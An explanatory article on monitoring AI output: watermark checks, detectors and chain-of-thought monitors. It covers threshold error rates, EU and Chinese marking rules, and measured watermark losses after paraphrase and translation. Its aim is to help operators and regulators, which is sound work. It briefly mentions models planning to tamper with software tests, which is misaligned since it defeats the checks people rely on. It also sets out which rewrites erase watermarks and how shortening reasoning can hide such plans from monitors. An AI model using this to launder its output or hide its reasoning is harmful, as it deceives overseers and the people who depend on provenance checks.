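# Telling innocent changes from deliberate evasion when monitoring AI output

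## What a monitor sees when a text has been changed

A monitor of AI output is an automatic check that scores a text and flags it when the score passes a set level. Universities run monitors on essays, publishers run them on manuscripts, and AI developers run them on what their own models write. Each relies on some trace that a language model leaves in its text. People often paraphrase, translate or shorten a text, or convert it to another format, before it reaches the monitor. A change like this, which keeps most of the meaning, is called a transformation. It can weaken the trace whether or not anyone intended it to.

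Suppose a language model writes a ten-page report in English. An assistant at an office in Lyon puts it through a translation program and asks a chatbot to shorten it, because the office needs it in French and the director reads one page at most. A consultant who has promised a client his own work puts the same report through the same two tools to hide that a model wrote it. The two final texts can be identical. Chatbots choose words partly at random, so in practice a few phrases may differ, but those differences have nothing to do with the consultant's motive. Ganesan (2025), in *CLSA*, found that translating and then summarising a text brought detection of four kinds of watermark close to chance, and described both steps as routine language processing.

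### Watermark checks, detectors and readers of reasoning text

A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's word choices that someone with a secret key can check. Language models write one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time and give every candidate for the next token a probability. Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID* (2024) describes a system that adjusts those probabilities slightly while the model writes. A checking program later compares the pattern in a text with the patterns expected in marked and unmarked text. The pattern can still be found after cropping, a few changed words or a mild paraphrase. Thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the program's confidence, and a short factual answer has little room for a pattern even before it is edited. The check covers only systems that add the mark. The ADM+S Centre's *Google's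 SynthID is the latest tool for catching AI-made content* points out that Google's tool will not flag text from ChatGPT, so a missing mark does not show that a human wrote the text.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which AI providers may sign voluntarily, requires an imperceptible watermark in free-form text longer than 200 tokens, or about 150 English words. This is the only marking the code requires for plain text, which cannot carry metadata, and the drafters accept that it may be less reliable than in very long text. The underlying duty in European law to mark AI output took effect on 2 August 2026, but the Commission gave systems already on the market until 2 December to comply. If the translation program used for the report in Lyon watermarks its output, the French text will carry that program's watermark, which will not show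 who wrote the English.

A detector works without a key, estimating from style or word probabilities whether a machine wrote the text. Turnitin, whose software many universities use on student work, bases its detector on the observation that language models pick probable words more consistently than people do. The program gives each sentence a score between 0 and 1, taking the surrounding text into account, and labels sentences above a threshold as AI. The document's score is the percentage of sentences with that label. Transforming a text can prevent such a program from scoring it. Turnitin's detector does not process English documents with fewer than 300 words of prose, and French is not among the seven languages it supports, so the report from Lyon would get no score.

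The third kind of monitor reads a model's chain of thought, the step-by-step reasoning that many models write before they answer. Those steps sometimes contain a plan that the answer leaves out, such as a plan to pass a software test by tampering with it. The monitor, usually a second language model, scores the steps for signs of trouble. Because it relies on what the steps state, swapping words for synonyms should affect it little, but shortening the text can make it miss the plan entirely if the short version drops the one sentence that revealed it. Here, the developer may be the one who changes the text, by summarising the reasoning before storing it or training the model to write fewer steps, before anyone outside the company has handled it.

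### Thresholds and error rates

All three kinds of monitor produce a score, and someone has to choose the threshold above which a text is flagged. A higher threshold means fewer false flags but more missed texts. The invented scores below, for a monitor meant to flag AI-written text, illustrate this trade-off.

| Texts | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five human-written texts | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.40, 0.70 |
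| Five AI-written texts | 0.35, 0.60, 0.80, 0.85, 0.90 |
| The same AI-written texts after translation | 0.05, 0.25, 0.45, 0.48, 0.55 |

At a threshold of 0.5, the monitor flags one of the five human texts, so its false-positive rate (FPR), the share it flags among texts it should leave alone, is 20%. It flags four of the five untranslated AI texts, so its true-positive rate (TPR), the share it flags among texts it should flag, is 80%. Raising the threshold to 0.75 lowers the FPR to zero and the TPR to 60%.

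AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups without fixing a threshold. It is the probability that a random text from the group the monitor should flag scores higher than a random text from the other group. Random guessing would give 0.5. Five AI texts and five human texts make 25 pairs, and the AI text scores higher in 22 of them, so the AUROC is 0.88. After translation, the AI text scores higher in only 14 pairs, so the AUROC drops to 0.56, and the monitor no longer catches any AI texts at the stricter threshold.

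Reporting AUROC alone would be a mistake. In *Attacking Only Half the Data*, Shill and Nandi (2026) paraphrased machine-written text and found that AUROC rose for five of nine detectors, but all nine caught fewer of the texts at a fixed threshold. People who run a monitor act on flags at one threshold, so the number that matters to them is usually the TPR at a stated FPR.

Even a small false-positive rate also produces many wrongful accusations when there are many texts to check. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (Saha, Juneja and colleagues, 2026) calculates the number for NeurIPS 2025, a machine-learning conference that collected over 75,000 peer reviews. If every reviewer had followed the rules, a false-positive rate of 0.1% would have meant 75 wrongful accusations, and 3% would have meant 2,250. Turnitin aims for a rate below 1% on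 whole documents and tests each new version of its detector on 700,000 academic papers that predate ChatGPT. To keep the rate that low, it lets some AI-written text go undetected. The company says a document it scores as half AI-written could be as much as 65% AI-written.

### Whether a text changed, whether the signal survived, and why

People who discuss a monitor's failures tend to confuse three questions: whether someone transformed the text, whether the signal survived, and whether that person meant to defeat the monitor. The first two questions have the same answers for the consultant and the assistant in Lyon, but the third has opposite answers.

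The text alone can often show whether it has been transformed, because rewriting leaves traces. Shill and Nandi concluded that the paraphrasing program they tested adds its own signature to a text without removing the original model's. Commercial products already use such traces. Turnitin's *How should I review the AI Writing report?* explains that the software highlights likely AI-generated text in one colour, or in another if an AI paraphraser has probably reworked it. These signs are not conclusive, and a careful human translator may leave none that a program could detect. If the operator has the original, comparing the two versions shows directly whether the text was changed.

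Running the monitor again is usually enough to check whether the signal survived. A high score on the changed text means that enough of the signal is left to detect. A low score is ambiguous if the operator has only the final text, because the rewriting may have removed the signal or the signal may never have been there. For example, a French page without a watermark could be a translation of watermarked English, a translation of English from a model that adds no watermark, or a person's own writing. An operator can tell these cases apart by also scoring the original, or by transforming a batch of texts with known origins and measuring how much their scores drop.

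Purpose is different because it is a fact about a person. A monitor that has only the text must give the assistant's page and the consultant's page the same score, and neither a better model nor a longer text would help. Suppose that 3 in 100 of the shortened translations reaching a monitor come from people hiding a source, and that those people use the same tools in the same way as everybody else. Then the text of a page gives no evidence of whether its sender is hiding a source, and even after the most careful reading, the operator should still put the chance of concealment at 3 in 100.

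A changed text gives evidence of purpose only where evaders work differently from other people. One example is the use of a humanizer, a service or model sold or built to make AI text pass as human-written. If a text shows the patterns of a known humanizer, deliberate evasion becomes more likely, perhaps much more. But this is stronger evidence that someone used the tool than of why they used it, since they may have mistaken it for a grammar checker. Turnitin makes this distinction in its guidance. The company describes humanizers, which it calls "bypassers", as tools that people use to evade detection, and says its software can identify text that has probably gone through one. It also says that it does not determine misconduct and that teachers should not act on the percentage alone. Turnitin has commercial and legal reasons for this caution, but it is also correct. The consultant's contract,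 drafts or messages would settle his case, but a text monitor receives none of them.

### Benign shifts and laundering

Benign shifts and laundering differ in purpose. A benign shift is a change in the texts a monitor receives that people make for reasons unrelated to the monitor. Laundering is transforming a text to make a monitor miss it, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If an office translates a report for unrelated reasons and the translation completely removes a watermark, the office has caused a benign shift. A consultant who rewrites the report to evade the monitor has laundered it, even if the watermark is still perfectly legible.

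The scores don't support treating benign shifts as a milder problem than deliberate evasion. If translation halves a monitor's true positive rate, it does so for everyone who translates, so the group that translates more texts does more harm. Suppose a monitor would have flagged 1,000 AI-written reports, of which offices translate 300 and launderers translate 10. If half the flags are lost in each group, offices account for 150 misses and launderers for 5. An operator who looks only for bad actors will concentrate on 5 of those 155 misses.

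Benign changes can also raise a text's score and get innocent people flagged. Many conferences let reviewers use AI to polish the grammar and flow of reviews they wrote themselves. When Saha and colleagues ran such polished reviews through two commercial detectors, each classified about 3% of them as AI-written. Someone laundering AI text has no reason to cause this kind of error, which comes from people using a permitted tool.

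### How often people use AI to edit

Rewriting text is one of the most common uses of chatbots. About two thirds of writing requests to ChatGPT ask it to modify text the user supplied, according to *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff and academic economists. The figure is widely repeated, for example by Saha and colleagues when they argue that AI involvement in peer reviews runs along a spectrum. The study took one message from each of about 1.1 million consumer conversations between May 2024 and June 2025 and used a language model to sort the messages into 24 categories. The two-thirds figure combines three of the five "Writing" categories: editing or critiquing supplied text, translating it, and generating an argument or a summary.

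Writing fell from 36% of all messages in the summer of 2024 to 24% a year later. Chatterji and colleagues put total traffic at about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025. If the two-thirds share held that month, people were sending ChatGPT about 400 million requests a day to work on text they already had.

The two-thirds figure somewhat overstates the share of requests that transform existing text, because a critique changes nothing until the user acts on it, and a request for an argument need not involve changing any text. The classifier also did not distinguish supplied text written by a person from text generated by another model, or identify motives, and some of those requests will have been laundering. The study does establish that the volume is enormous and that the requests include translating and summarising, the operations the consultant used. It would take an extraordinary amount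 of concealment to account for most of that volume.

More recent office data point the same way. Counts, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI in the Enterprise*, classified 175,274 prompts that people sent to Microsoft's M365 Copilot Chat in one week of February 2026, and almost a quarter asked for edits to text. The broader category of refining content had grown from under 22% of prompts to 28.5% between June and September 2025. The share varies by occupation, from 17% in software and IT to 38% in real estate. The sample leaves out educational institutions, some European customers, and edits that people make with Copilot directly inside a document, so the amount of AI editing in these companies is probably higher. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) reports that ChatGPT has also grown, to more than a billion users, and that writing is still among its three leading uses.

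The pattern looks different for students, at least in one collection of undergraduates' chats. *How Students (Really) Use ChatGPT* (2025) sorts their messages into five categories, the smallest of which is requests to reword, polish or translate the student's own text. It also notes that these requests cluster in writing-intensive courses, where a university is most likely to run a detector.

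## Deciding in advance which changes are allowed

How well a monitor works depends partly on which changes its operator permits. Suppose a conference runs a detector on 1,000 peer reviews and gets these hypothetical results.

| Reviews | Number | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Written by a person without AI | 600 | 3 |
| Written by a person, then polished by AI | 300 | 9 |
| Written by AI | 100 | 80 |

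The detector flags the same 92 reviews whatever the conference's policy, but the policy determines which flags are correct. If the conference bans all use of AI, the detector should flag the 400 reviews in the last two rows. It flags 89 of them, a true-positive rate of 22%. If the conference lets reviewers polish their own writing with AI, the detector should flag only the 100 in the last row, and its true-positive rate is 80%. The nine flags on polished reviews then become false accusations, which raises the number of wrongly accused reviewers from 3 to 12.

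An organiser who sees these figures before settling the rule can choose the rule that makes the detector look better. Similarly, if translation defeats a watermark, the tester can call translation an unusual attack, leave it out of the main result and report a good score. Listing the permitted changes in advance prevents such choices. The list also affects the threshold, which operators usually set by scoring texts that the monitor should not flag. If the rule permits polishing, those texts have to include polished ones. The conference also has to set the rule before reviewers write their reviews, or they cannot follow it.

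Each entry should be specific enough for someone else to repeat the change. "Paraphrase" could mean replacing five words or having a model rewrite every sentence three times, and a watermark might survive the first but not the second. A useful entry includes the tool, the instruction, the number of passes and how much shorter the text may become.

### From reformatting to humanizers

The table runs from changes that leave every word in place to tools that people buy to avoid detection. "Compression" can mean packing a file to save space or shortening a text. The table lists shortening under summary.

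| Change | What it preserves | Innocent reasons | What it may destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reformatting (fonts, headings, line breaks) | Every word, in order | House style, easier reading on a phone | Hidden characters, and any mark that depends on layout |
| File conversion (Word to PDF, pasting into a web form) | Usually every word | The recipient accepts only one format | Metadata, including a record that AI made the text |
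| File compression | The whole file, once unpacked | Limits on the size of emails | Nothing in the text, but a monitor that cannot open the archive has nothing to score |
| Grammar correction | Meaning and most of the wording | Writing in a second language | A little of a watermark, and mistakes that made the text look human |
| Translation | Meaning, and usually the order of points | Readers who do not know the language | The original word choices and the watermark in them |
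| Summary | The main points | Readers with little time | Most of the wording, the length a monitor needs, and possibly the one revealing sentence in reasoning text |
| Paraphrase | Meaning | Plain language for lay readers, a change of tone | Patterns of word choice that watermark checks and detectors rely on |
| Humanizer | Meaning, if the tool works well | Mistaking it for a grammar checker, or fearing a false flag on one's own writing | Whatever patterns its makers think detectors look for |

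A person might write an entire essay themselves and then run it through a humanizer for fear of being falsely accused of using AI. They mean to influence the monitor, but they have no AI authorship to hide. A rule against humanizers would prohibit this, and so would a ban on all AI use, because the humanizer rewrote the essay. A rule against concealing AI authorship would not. The operator has to decide how to treat such cases before one arises.

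Permitting two changes separately also leaves open whether people may combine them. The assistant in Lyon translated the report and then shortened it, the combination that Ganesan found so damaging to watermarks. An operator who expects that sequence in ordinary work needs to list and test it as a separate case.

### The same change under different rules

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of AI systems to mark text their systems generate or manipulate. It exempts standard editing and changes that do not substantially alter the input or its meaning. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this exemption to grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing, format conversion, technical compression and AI translation. AI summaries need a mark, and so does paraphrase that goes beyond minor correction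 to change style, structure and meaning.

These categories are based on how a change affects a text's meaning, but a watermark depends on the exact words. The guidelines count translation as a minor alteration, even though it can replace every word that carried the watermark. An operator who copied the exempt list and assumed the monitor would still work after every change on it would be wrong about translation.

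Article 50 is a provenance rule, meaning it concerns whether AI produced a text. It does not require the translation program used in Lyon to mark its French version, but it does require the chatbot that shortened that version to mark its output. The final page should therefore carry the chatbot's watermark even if a person wrote every word of the English report.

Translation does not in itself break any provenance rule, but it can matter a great deal where someone is judging authorship. If a student writes a history essay in Polish and has a program translate it into English, the student has still supplied the argument, but in an English composition course the program would have supplied much of what the teacher is grading. The guidelines do not settle such cases, so a university has to write its own rule. They class students' use of AI for homework as personal use, which falls outside the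 Act's duties on users, although the provider must still mark the output.

The European Commission leaves intermediate steps such as chains of thought outside the marking duty. An AI developer that monitors reasoning text must therefore also decide for itself which changes to allow, for example whether a summary may replace the full reasoning in its records.

### A ban on AI use and a rule that permits polishing

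A ban on AI is easy to state, but enforcing it requires a monitor sensitive enough to separate texts that no AI has touched from all others. A reviewer who lets a chatbot correct six commas has broken the ban and left almost no trace. Watermarks may not help, since European law does not require them on text that AI has only corrected. The organiser also has to say whether the ban covers the grammar checker in a word processor, which some reviewers may not think of as AI.

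To enforce a polishing rule, a monitor must distinguish a person's review that AI has reworded from one that AI composed. One reviewer might write a full page of criticism and ask a chatbot to make it read better, while another types "weak baselines, unclear proofs, reject" and asks for a page. Both reviews may end up with AI wording in every sentence. The rule permits the first and forbids the second because of where the criticisms came from, but a detector scores only the wording. A detector can also miss a violation when a reviewer takes all the criticisms from a chatbot and writes them up in their own words.

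Saha and colleagues concluded that conferences cannot currently enforce polishing rules. A ban avoids the question of who had the ideas, but in the invented example the detector missed 78% of the reviews that broke the ban, nearly all of them polished ones, so enforcement would mostly have punished the heaviest users. A conference that prefers the polishing rule can ask reviewers to keep the draft they wrote before using AI, which supplies the evidence that the finished review lacks.

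### The EU code on adding and removing marks

The European Commission's code of practice, published in June 2026, sets out how providers can meet the marking duty. In mid-November, the European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories to the section for providers, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Providers that have not signed must show the authorities that their own measures are adequate. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) gives the maximum fine for failing to mark output as €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

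The European Commission's code distinguishes free-form text, such as a chat reply, from text inside a file format such as Word or PDF. A file needs both a watermark and digitally signed metadata recording that AI made or altered the content. Free-form text over 200 tokens needs only the watermark. If someone copies a chatbot's answer out of a Word file and into an email, the metadata stays in the file and only the watermark carries over.

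Measure 1.2 of the code, which covers removing marks, is narrower than the duty to add them. When a signatory's system receives a file with metadata marks, the company must keep them where technically feasible and must not intentionally alter or remove them. It may change metadata in good faith where legitimate processing requires it, for example to keep the information accurate after a later step, or for security audits and research. Signatories' terms of use or documentation must also forbid users and third parties from intentionally removing or tampering with metadata marks, with the same exceptions. Developers of open-source systems need only tell users that leaving the marks intact is good practice.

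Neither provision mentions watermarks. A user who paraphrases a chatbot's answer until the watermark disappears has not touched any metadata, so the prohibition that the code requires would not apply to him, whatever his motive. A company could write broader terms of its own.

The code bars signatories from selling, offering or advertising tools whose purpose is to circumvent machine-readable marks, including watermarks. A translation program that erases watermarks as a side effect has a different purpose, so the ban does not cover it. A humanizer is harder to classify if its makers advertise it only as a way to evade style detectors, which do not read marks. Its makers are also unlikely to sign the code.

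Article 50 itself may apply to them more directly, because a humanizer is an AI system that produces text and its provider may have to mark the output. The European Commission's guidelines are unclear on this. Under their general test, editing needs a mark if it materially affects "meaning, style or intent", which seems to describe what a humanizer does. But their example of paraphrase that needs a mark changes style, structure and meaning together, and a humanizer's makers would reply that their tool keeps the meaning. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

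### What a mark must withstand

Under Measure 3.3 of the European Commission's code, marking and detection must be robust to "typical processing operations". The measure lists the following operations in three groups, each ending in "etc."

| Group | Named operations that can affect text | Named operations mainly for images, sound and video |
|---|---|---|
| Changes in place | Word substitution, homoglyphs, change of file format, screenshots | Adding or removing noise, filtering, recompression, screen recording, voice enhancement |
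| Changes that shift the content's position | Inserting or deleting characters, paraphrasing, translation cycles, cropping | Mirroring, scaling, rotation, change of aspect ratio, pitch shifting, time stretching |
| Passing through a physical or analogue form | Printing and scanning, including optical character recognition | Playing and re-recording sound, filming a screen |

A translation cycle takes a text into another language and back. The list doesn't include one-way translation or summary, the two things the assistant in Lyon did. A regulator could read the "etc." as covering them, but a provider could test every named operation without learning anything about either. Marks must also survive local changes, such as a user blurring faces in a picture before submitting it for checking.

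The code classifies these operations without regard to motive. For example, its list of typical processing includes swapping homoglyphs, which are characters from different alphabets that look almost the same, such as the Latin and Cyrillic "a". Few people swap them by accident, and the code's glossary includes a warning that people may use them to confuse text marks. Listing them as typical still makes sense for a provider, because the mark has to survive the substitution whoever made it.

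A separate heading covers malicious attempts to copy, remove, regenerate or modify marks, and its wording is weaker. Signatories must ensure that their marks are robust to typical processing, but for attacks they only have to ensure that someone assesses robustness. Both requirements apply only as far as is technically feasible. Signatories choose which attacks to consider, based on plausible threats. The assessment should measure whether the checking system can detect that someone has tampered with a mark to misrepresent where the content came from. Paraphrasing may be enough to remove a watermark from text, so the same rewritten page could belong in either the test for typical processing or the test for attacks.

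Under Measure 3.2, a company measures how accurately its checker finds marks in unaltered content, and how accuracy varies with length, size, diversity and subject matter. The samples must include both the company's own marked output and other content, and as far as possible the company should not have used them to develop the system. Measure 3.3 requires the same performance metrics after typical processing and attacks. The code lists the error rate as one possible metric, which its glossary describes as the chance of wrongly classifying content as AI-made. That rate alone would be a poor measure of robustness, because paraphrasing usually removes a mark and the rate doesn't count missed marks. A useful test also measures how many marked texts the checker still catches.

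Commitment 4 requires companies to test before release and regularly afterwards, under realistic conditions. The code sets no passing score for any of the operations. Until recognised benchmarks exist, signatories use internal benchmarks and industry practice, and they may bring in outside experts or rely on tests by the supplier of the model or watermark. One company could therefore test paraphrasing with light synonym changes and another with full rewrites, and both could report that their marks survive paraphrasing. The code assesses a company's marking techniques together, so signed metadata can make up for a weak watermark in a PDF. In free-form text, however, the watermark has to meet the standard alone.

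Outsiders, such as the consultant's client, may not be able to check these results. Companies may restrict watermark checks on free-form text to verified experts with a legitimate need, such as universities, journalists and independent researchers, because low-confidence results could mislead the public.

### Rules that depend on malice

Chinese law makes motive an explicit part of the test for removing AI labels. The central government's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), which took effect on 1 September 2025, require AI services to put a visible label on certain kinds of output and a hidden one in the file's metadata. They encourage watermarks but do not require them, so copying plain text out of its file can remove its only hidden label.

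Online platforms must check the metadata of what users publish. If the metadata contains an AI label, the platform tells readers that the content is AI-generated. If there is no label but the user says AI made the content, the platform tells readers that it may be AI-generated. If the platform finds only other traces of AI generation, it marks the content as "suspected". The platform does not have to find out why a label is missing. The reason can be lawful, since a service may supply output without a visible label at a user's request if it explains the user's obligations and keeps the relevant logs for at least six months.

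Article 10 of the measures forbids organisations and individuals to "maliciously" delete, alter, fabricate or conceal labels, or to provide others with tools or services for doing so. The measures do not define malice, and they leave penalties to other laws. Someone who strips the label from a document to pass it off as his own work has probably broken this rule, but an office worker who loses the label by pasting the document into an email presumably has not.

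Both the European code and the Chinese measures judge providers mostly by whether marks are present, and the code also requires the marks to survive. The prohibitions on removing marks, which apply to users as well, depend on intent. This division is practical because a provider can measure how often a watermark survives paraphrasing without knowing anything about the people who paraphrase, while a rule that punished everyone whose editing erased a mark would punish many translators. The bans on circumvention tools are an exception because they apply to companies and depend on purpose, though a tool's advertising is easier to examine than a user's motives. Another exception is that Chinese users who publish AI-generated content must declare it whether or not they mean to deceive anyone.

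An operator can divide the list of changes in the same way. Every change that people commonly make belongs in the robustness test, including those the rule of conduct forbids. Under that rule, some changes are forbidden outright and others only when someone makes them to avoid the monitor.

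## What rewriting does to a watermark

An operator who has listed the permitted changes still has to find out how much of the signal each one removes. For a watermark, the operator can calculate much of this, because the checking program mostly counts words. The calculation is easiest for the green list design from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023).

### How a green list works

1. The developer keeps a secret key.
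2. Before the model writes each word, a program combines the key with the preceding word or words and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The same key and the same preceding words always produce the same split.
3. The program slightly raises the probability of every green word, and the model picks a word as usual. If "large" and "big" fit equally well and only "large" is green, the model becomes likelier to write "large". If only one word fits, the boost rarely changes anything.
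4. Later, someone with the key goes through a text, rebuilds the split at each position from the words before it, and counts the green words.

People who write without the key also use green words, but only by luck. Let γ (gamma) be the share of the vocabulary on the green list, T the number of words in the text and G the number that are green. Luck alone would produce about γT green words. The score is

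z = (G − γT) / √(γ(1 − γ)T)

The fraction divides the surplus of green words by the standard deviation, the typical size of a surplus or shortfall due to chance. *BiMark* (2025), a later design that also uses the green list, calls this a one-proportion z-test, a standard check of whether a share differs from what chance would produce.

If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked 300-word text should contain about 150 green words, with a standard deviation of about 8.7. A text of that length with 210 green words, or 70%, has a z-score of about 6.9. This is well above the threshold of 4 that Tamim and Khan (2026) use to flag green-list texts in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, which unmarked text should exceed about three times in 100,000. A 100-word text with the same share of green words would only just reach 4, because z grows with the square root of the length.

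### How much survives when words change

Suppose someone replaces each word with probability r, and the green list at each position depends on the h words before it. An original word still counts as evidence only if those h words are also original. If any of them has changed, the checker computes a different list, and the original word is green only by chance. The probability that a word and the h words before it all survive is (1 − r)^(h+1), so about that share of the signal remains.

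The table gives the average z for the 300-word text. A value of h = 0 means that the same words are green throughout.

| Share of words replaced | h = 0 | h = 1 | h = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 | 6.9 | 6.9 |
| 20% | 5.5 | 4.4 | 2.3 |
| 40% | 4.2 | 2.5 | 0.5 |

A longer text can make up for the loss. With 40% of the words replaced, the average score reaches 4 at about 770 words when h = 1, but it would take about 16,500 words when h = 4.

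These are averages, and the scores of individual texts vary by chance by about one point in either direction. If the average is 4.4 and the threshold is 4, roughly a third of marked texts will go undetected. In the example above, half of marked texts will go undetected at 770 words.

The setting h = 0 does best in the table, but its list never changes. *Robust Text Watermarking for Large Language Models via Dual Semantic Embeddings* (Schäfer, Pilaszewicz and Wunder, 2026) explains that a fixed list is easier for outsiders to work out, while a longer window of preceding words hides the pattern better but makes the watermark easier to break through ordinary editing.

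The formula treats each word as one token and assumes that the text's length and order stay fixed. It also assumes that words are replaced independently, that every word carries equal evidence, and that a replacement is green only by chance. Real paraphrase breaks most of these assumptions. For example, when a person rewrites one paragraph and leaves the next alone, the changes are clustered and the untouched paragraph keeps its whole signal. Changing the same number of words throughout the text would weaken the watermark more.

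An experiment in *ChainMark* (2026) suggests that the formula underestimates how much of the score survives rewriting. The paper's watermark restricts which words may follow which, so each word's evidence depends on the one before it, as with h = 1. *ChainMark* translated 300 marked texts of 200 tokens separately into French, German, Russian and Chinese and back, which gave 1,200 rewritten texts. The share of the score that survived was at or above (1 − r)², where r came from counting the changed tokens. By that formula, the score halves once about 29% of the words have changed.

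The formula has no term for why the words changed, so the assistant and the consultant would lower the expected score equally by replacing the same words. But rewriting intended to remove a watermark can remove more of it than ordinary rewriting does.

### SynthID-Text's tournament

SynthID-Text, the system Google built for its Gemini models, also uses a key and the preceding words, but it chooses each word through a knockout tournament instead of using a green list (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024, *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*).

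In the experiments, a program combines the key with the last four tokens and uses the result to give every candidate word a row of scores, each 0 or 1. The two values are equally likely and look random, but anyone with the key can recompute them. The model then draws a set of candidates according to its own probabilities, so a likely word may be drawn several times. The program pairs the candidates at random, and the one with the higher first score in each pair advances. The second round compares second scores, and so on, with ties broken at random. The model writes the word that wins the last round.

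Raschka's *How Claude's Text Watermarking Works* gives a small three-round example in which the model has to finish the sentence "The weather today is cold and".

| Candidate | Model's probability | First score | Second score | Third score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| grey | 50% | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| overcast | 30% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| gloomy | 15% | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| cloudy | 5% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The tournament starts with eight entries, four of which are "grey". "Overcast" wins its first match on a tie-break and its second by 1 to 0 against "grey", then loses the final to another "grey" on the third score. After different preceding words, the coin tosses would come out differently and "overcast" might win. When every match has exactly two entrants, each word keeps its original probability on average, so readers do not see the model favouring particular words.

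To check a text, the program recalculates the scores of its words and averages them. Unmarked text should average about a half and marked text somewhat more. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds, which gives 30 small pieces of evidence per word instead of the one a green list gives. The check does not require the language model or the user's prompt.

When someone replaces a word, the new word gets new random scores, and so do the next four words, because their scores depended on the old one. The h = 4 column is therefore the closest guide to how quickly the evidence disappears. Using 30 scores per word makes the watermark stronger before any rewriting, but it does not raise the share of words that keep their evidence.

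### Measured losses after paraphrase and translation

Several teams measured how real rewriting affects watermarks, using thresholds meant to flag 1% of innocent texts. For *Watermark under Fire* (2024), in tests updated in 2025, Liang, Wang and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter model write conclusions for academic papers. They used one program to paraphrase about 40% of each text, and another to translate the texts into French and back. Schäfer and colleagues had a smaller model continue passages of web text for 200 tokens, then asked GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase the results or translate them into German or French. In *WoE Wrote It?* (August 2026), te Lintelo, Wu and Picek used a separate model to paraphrase watermarked texts of about 300 tokens.

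| Test | Watermark | TPR before | TPR after paraphrase | TPR after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang and colleagues | Green list that depends on preceding words | 99.3% | 48.5% | 22.2% (French and back) |
| Liang and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 99.8% | 49.8% | 23.2% (French and back) |
| Liang and colleagues | Fixed green list (h = 0) | 99.3% | 87.7% | 92.1% (French and back) |
| Schäfer and colleagues | Green list that depends on preceding words | 99.9% | 19.9% | 2.7% (German), 1.9% (French) |
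| Schäfer and colleagues | SynthID-Text | 99.9% | 42.3% | 2.3% (German), 2.5% (French) |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Mark inside the model OLMoE | 95.3% | 34.9% | Not tested |
| te Lintelo and colleagues | Mark inside the model DeepSeek | 91.6% | 57.0% | Not tested |

The fixed green list did much better than the others, as the formula predicts for h = 0. The formula also explains why translating a text into French weakens the watermark more than translating it into French and back. Translating back into English often restores the original words, sometimes several in a row. A French page contains hardly any of the original words, so r is close to 1 and almost none of the watermark survives. A detection rate of 2.5% is barely above the 1% that the same threshold should flag by accident. If the English report in Lyon carried a SynthID-Text mark, the assistant probably erased it just by translating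 the report, before asking the chatbot to shorten anything.

Schäfer and colleagues set their thresholds on unmarked English text and did not paraphrase or translate any innocent texts. They warn that rewriting may shift the scores of innocent text too, so the false-positive rate after translation is unknown. If that rate were 2.5%, the French result for SynthID-Text would be no better than guessing.

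The study by te Lintelo and colleagues does include that control. They worked with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and send each token through only a few. They trained three secretly chosen experts to favour words from a green list. Because the mark is in the model, a thief who copies the model also copies the mark. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds the places where the secret experts were active, and counts the green words that follow.

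Across eight models, this caught an average of 92.5% of unchanged marked texts. Paraphrasing, tested on two of the models, changed both the words and where the experts became active. Detection fell to 34.9% for one model and 57.0% for the other, but the monitor flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased innocent texts. The paraphrases kept much of the meaning. On a similarity scale where unrelated texts score 0 and identical texts 1, they scored 0.63 against their originals, compared with 0.13 for two separate answers to the same prompt. Operators of other watermarks would have to repeat the test on innocent text before assuming that paraphrasing causes almost no extra false accusations.

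The choice of innocent texts affected the threshold even before any paraphrasing. For one model, a threshold based only on its own unmarked output would have flagged 4.7% of human text. The researchers therefore also used human writing, text from another family of models and text from a harmless retrained version of the same model, and took the highest threshold needed for any of the four sources.

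Tamim and Khan report the worst results, from 846 paraphrases that passed checks on meaning, length and amount of change. For 200 of these, the detectors had caught the watermark in the original text, and they missed it in 199 of the paraphrases. But the detectors had also missed between 70% and 83% of watermarked texts before any paraphrasing, depending on the watermark. The texts they did catch had probably scored just above the threshold, so a small loss was enough to push them below it. That may be why even the fixed green list failed every time here, after doing so well in the tests by Liang and colleagues. Two of the three watermarks ran on a very small model, and the SynthID-Text version was an open-source copy, not Google's own system.

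The SynthID-Text checker wrongly flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased human texts (5.4%), while the two green-list checkers flagged none of 237. The threshold probably caused these errors, not the paraphrasing, because the checker flagged anything that scored above 0.53 and unmarked text averages about 0.5. An operator who used that configuration unchanged would wrongly accuse far more people than the z = 4 rule allows.

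A watermark can also fail when nobody has rewritten the text. Liang and colleagues inserted marked passages into longer human-written texts. The SynthID-Text check caught 82.9% of the texts when the marked passage made up a quarter of the whole, but only 3.9% when it made up a tenth. Quoting one paragraph of a chatbot's answer in a long memo dilutes the mark in the same way. Scoring the memo paragraph by paragraph could help if the paragraphs are long enough, though each extra check adds another chance of a false flag.

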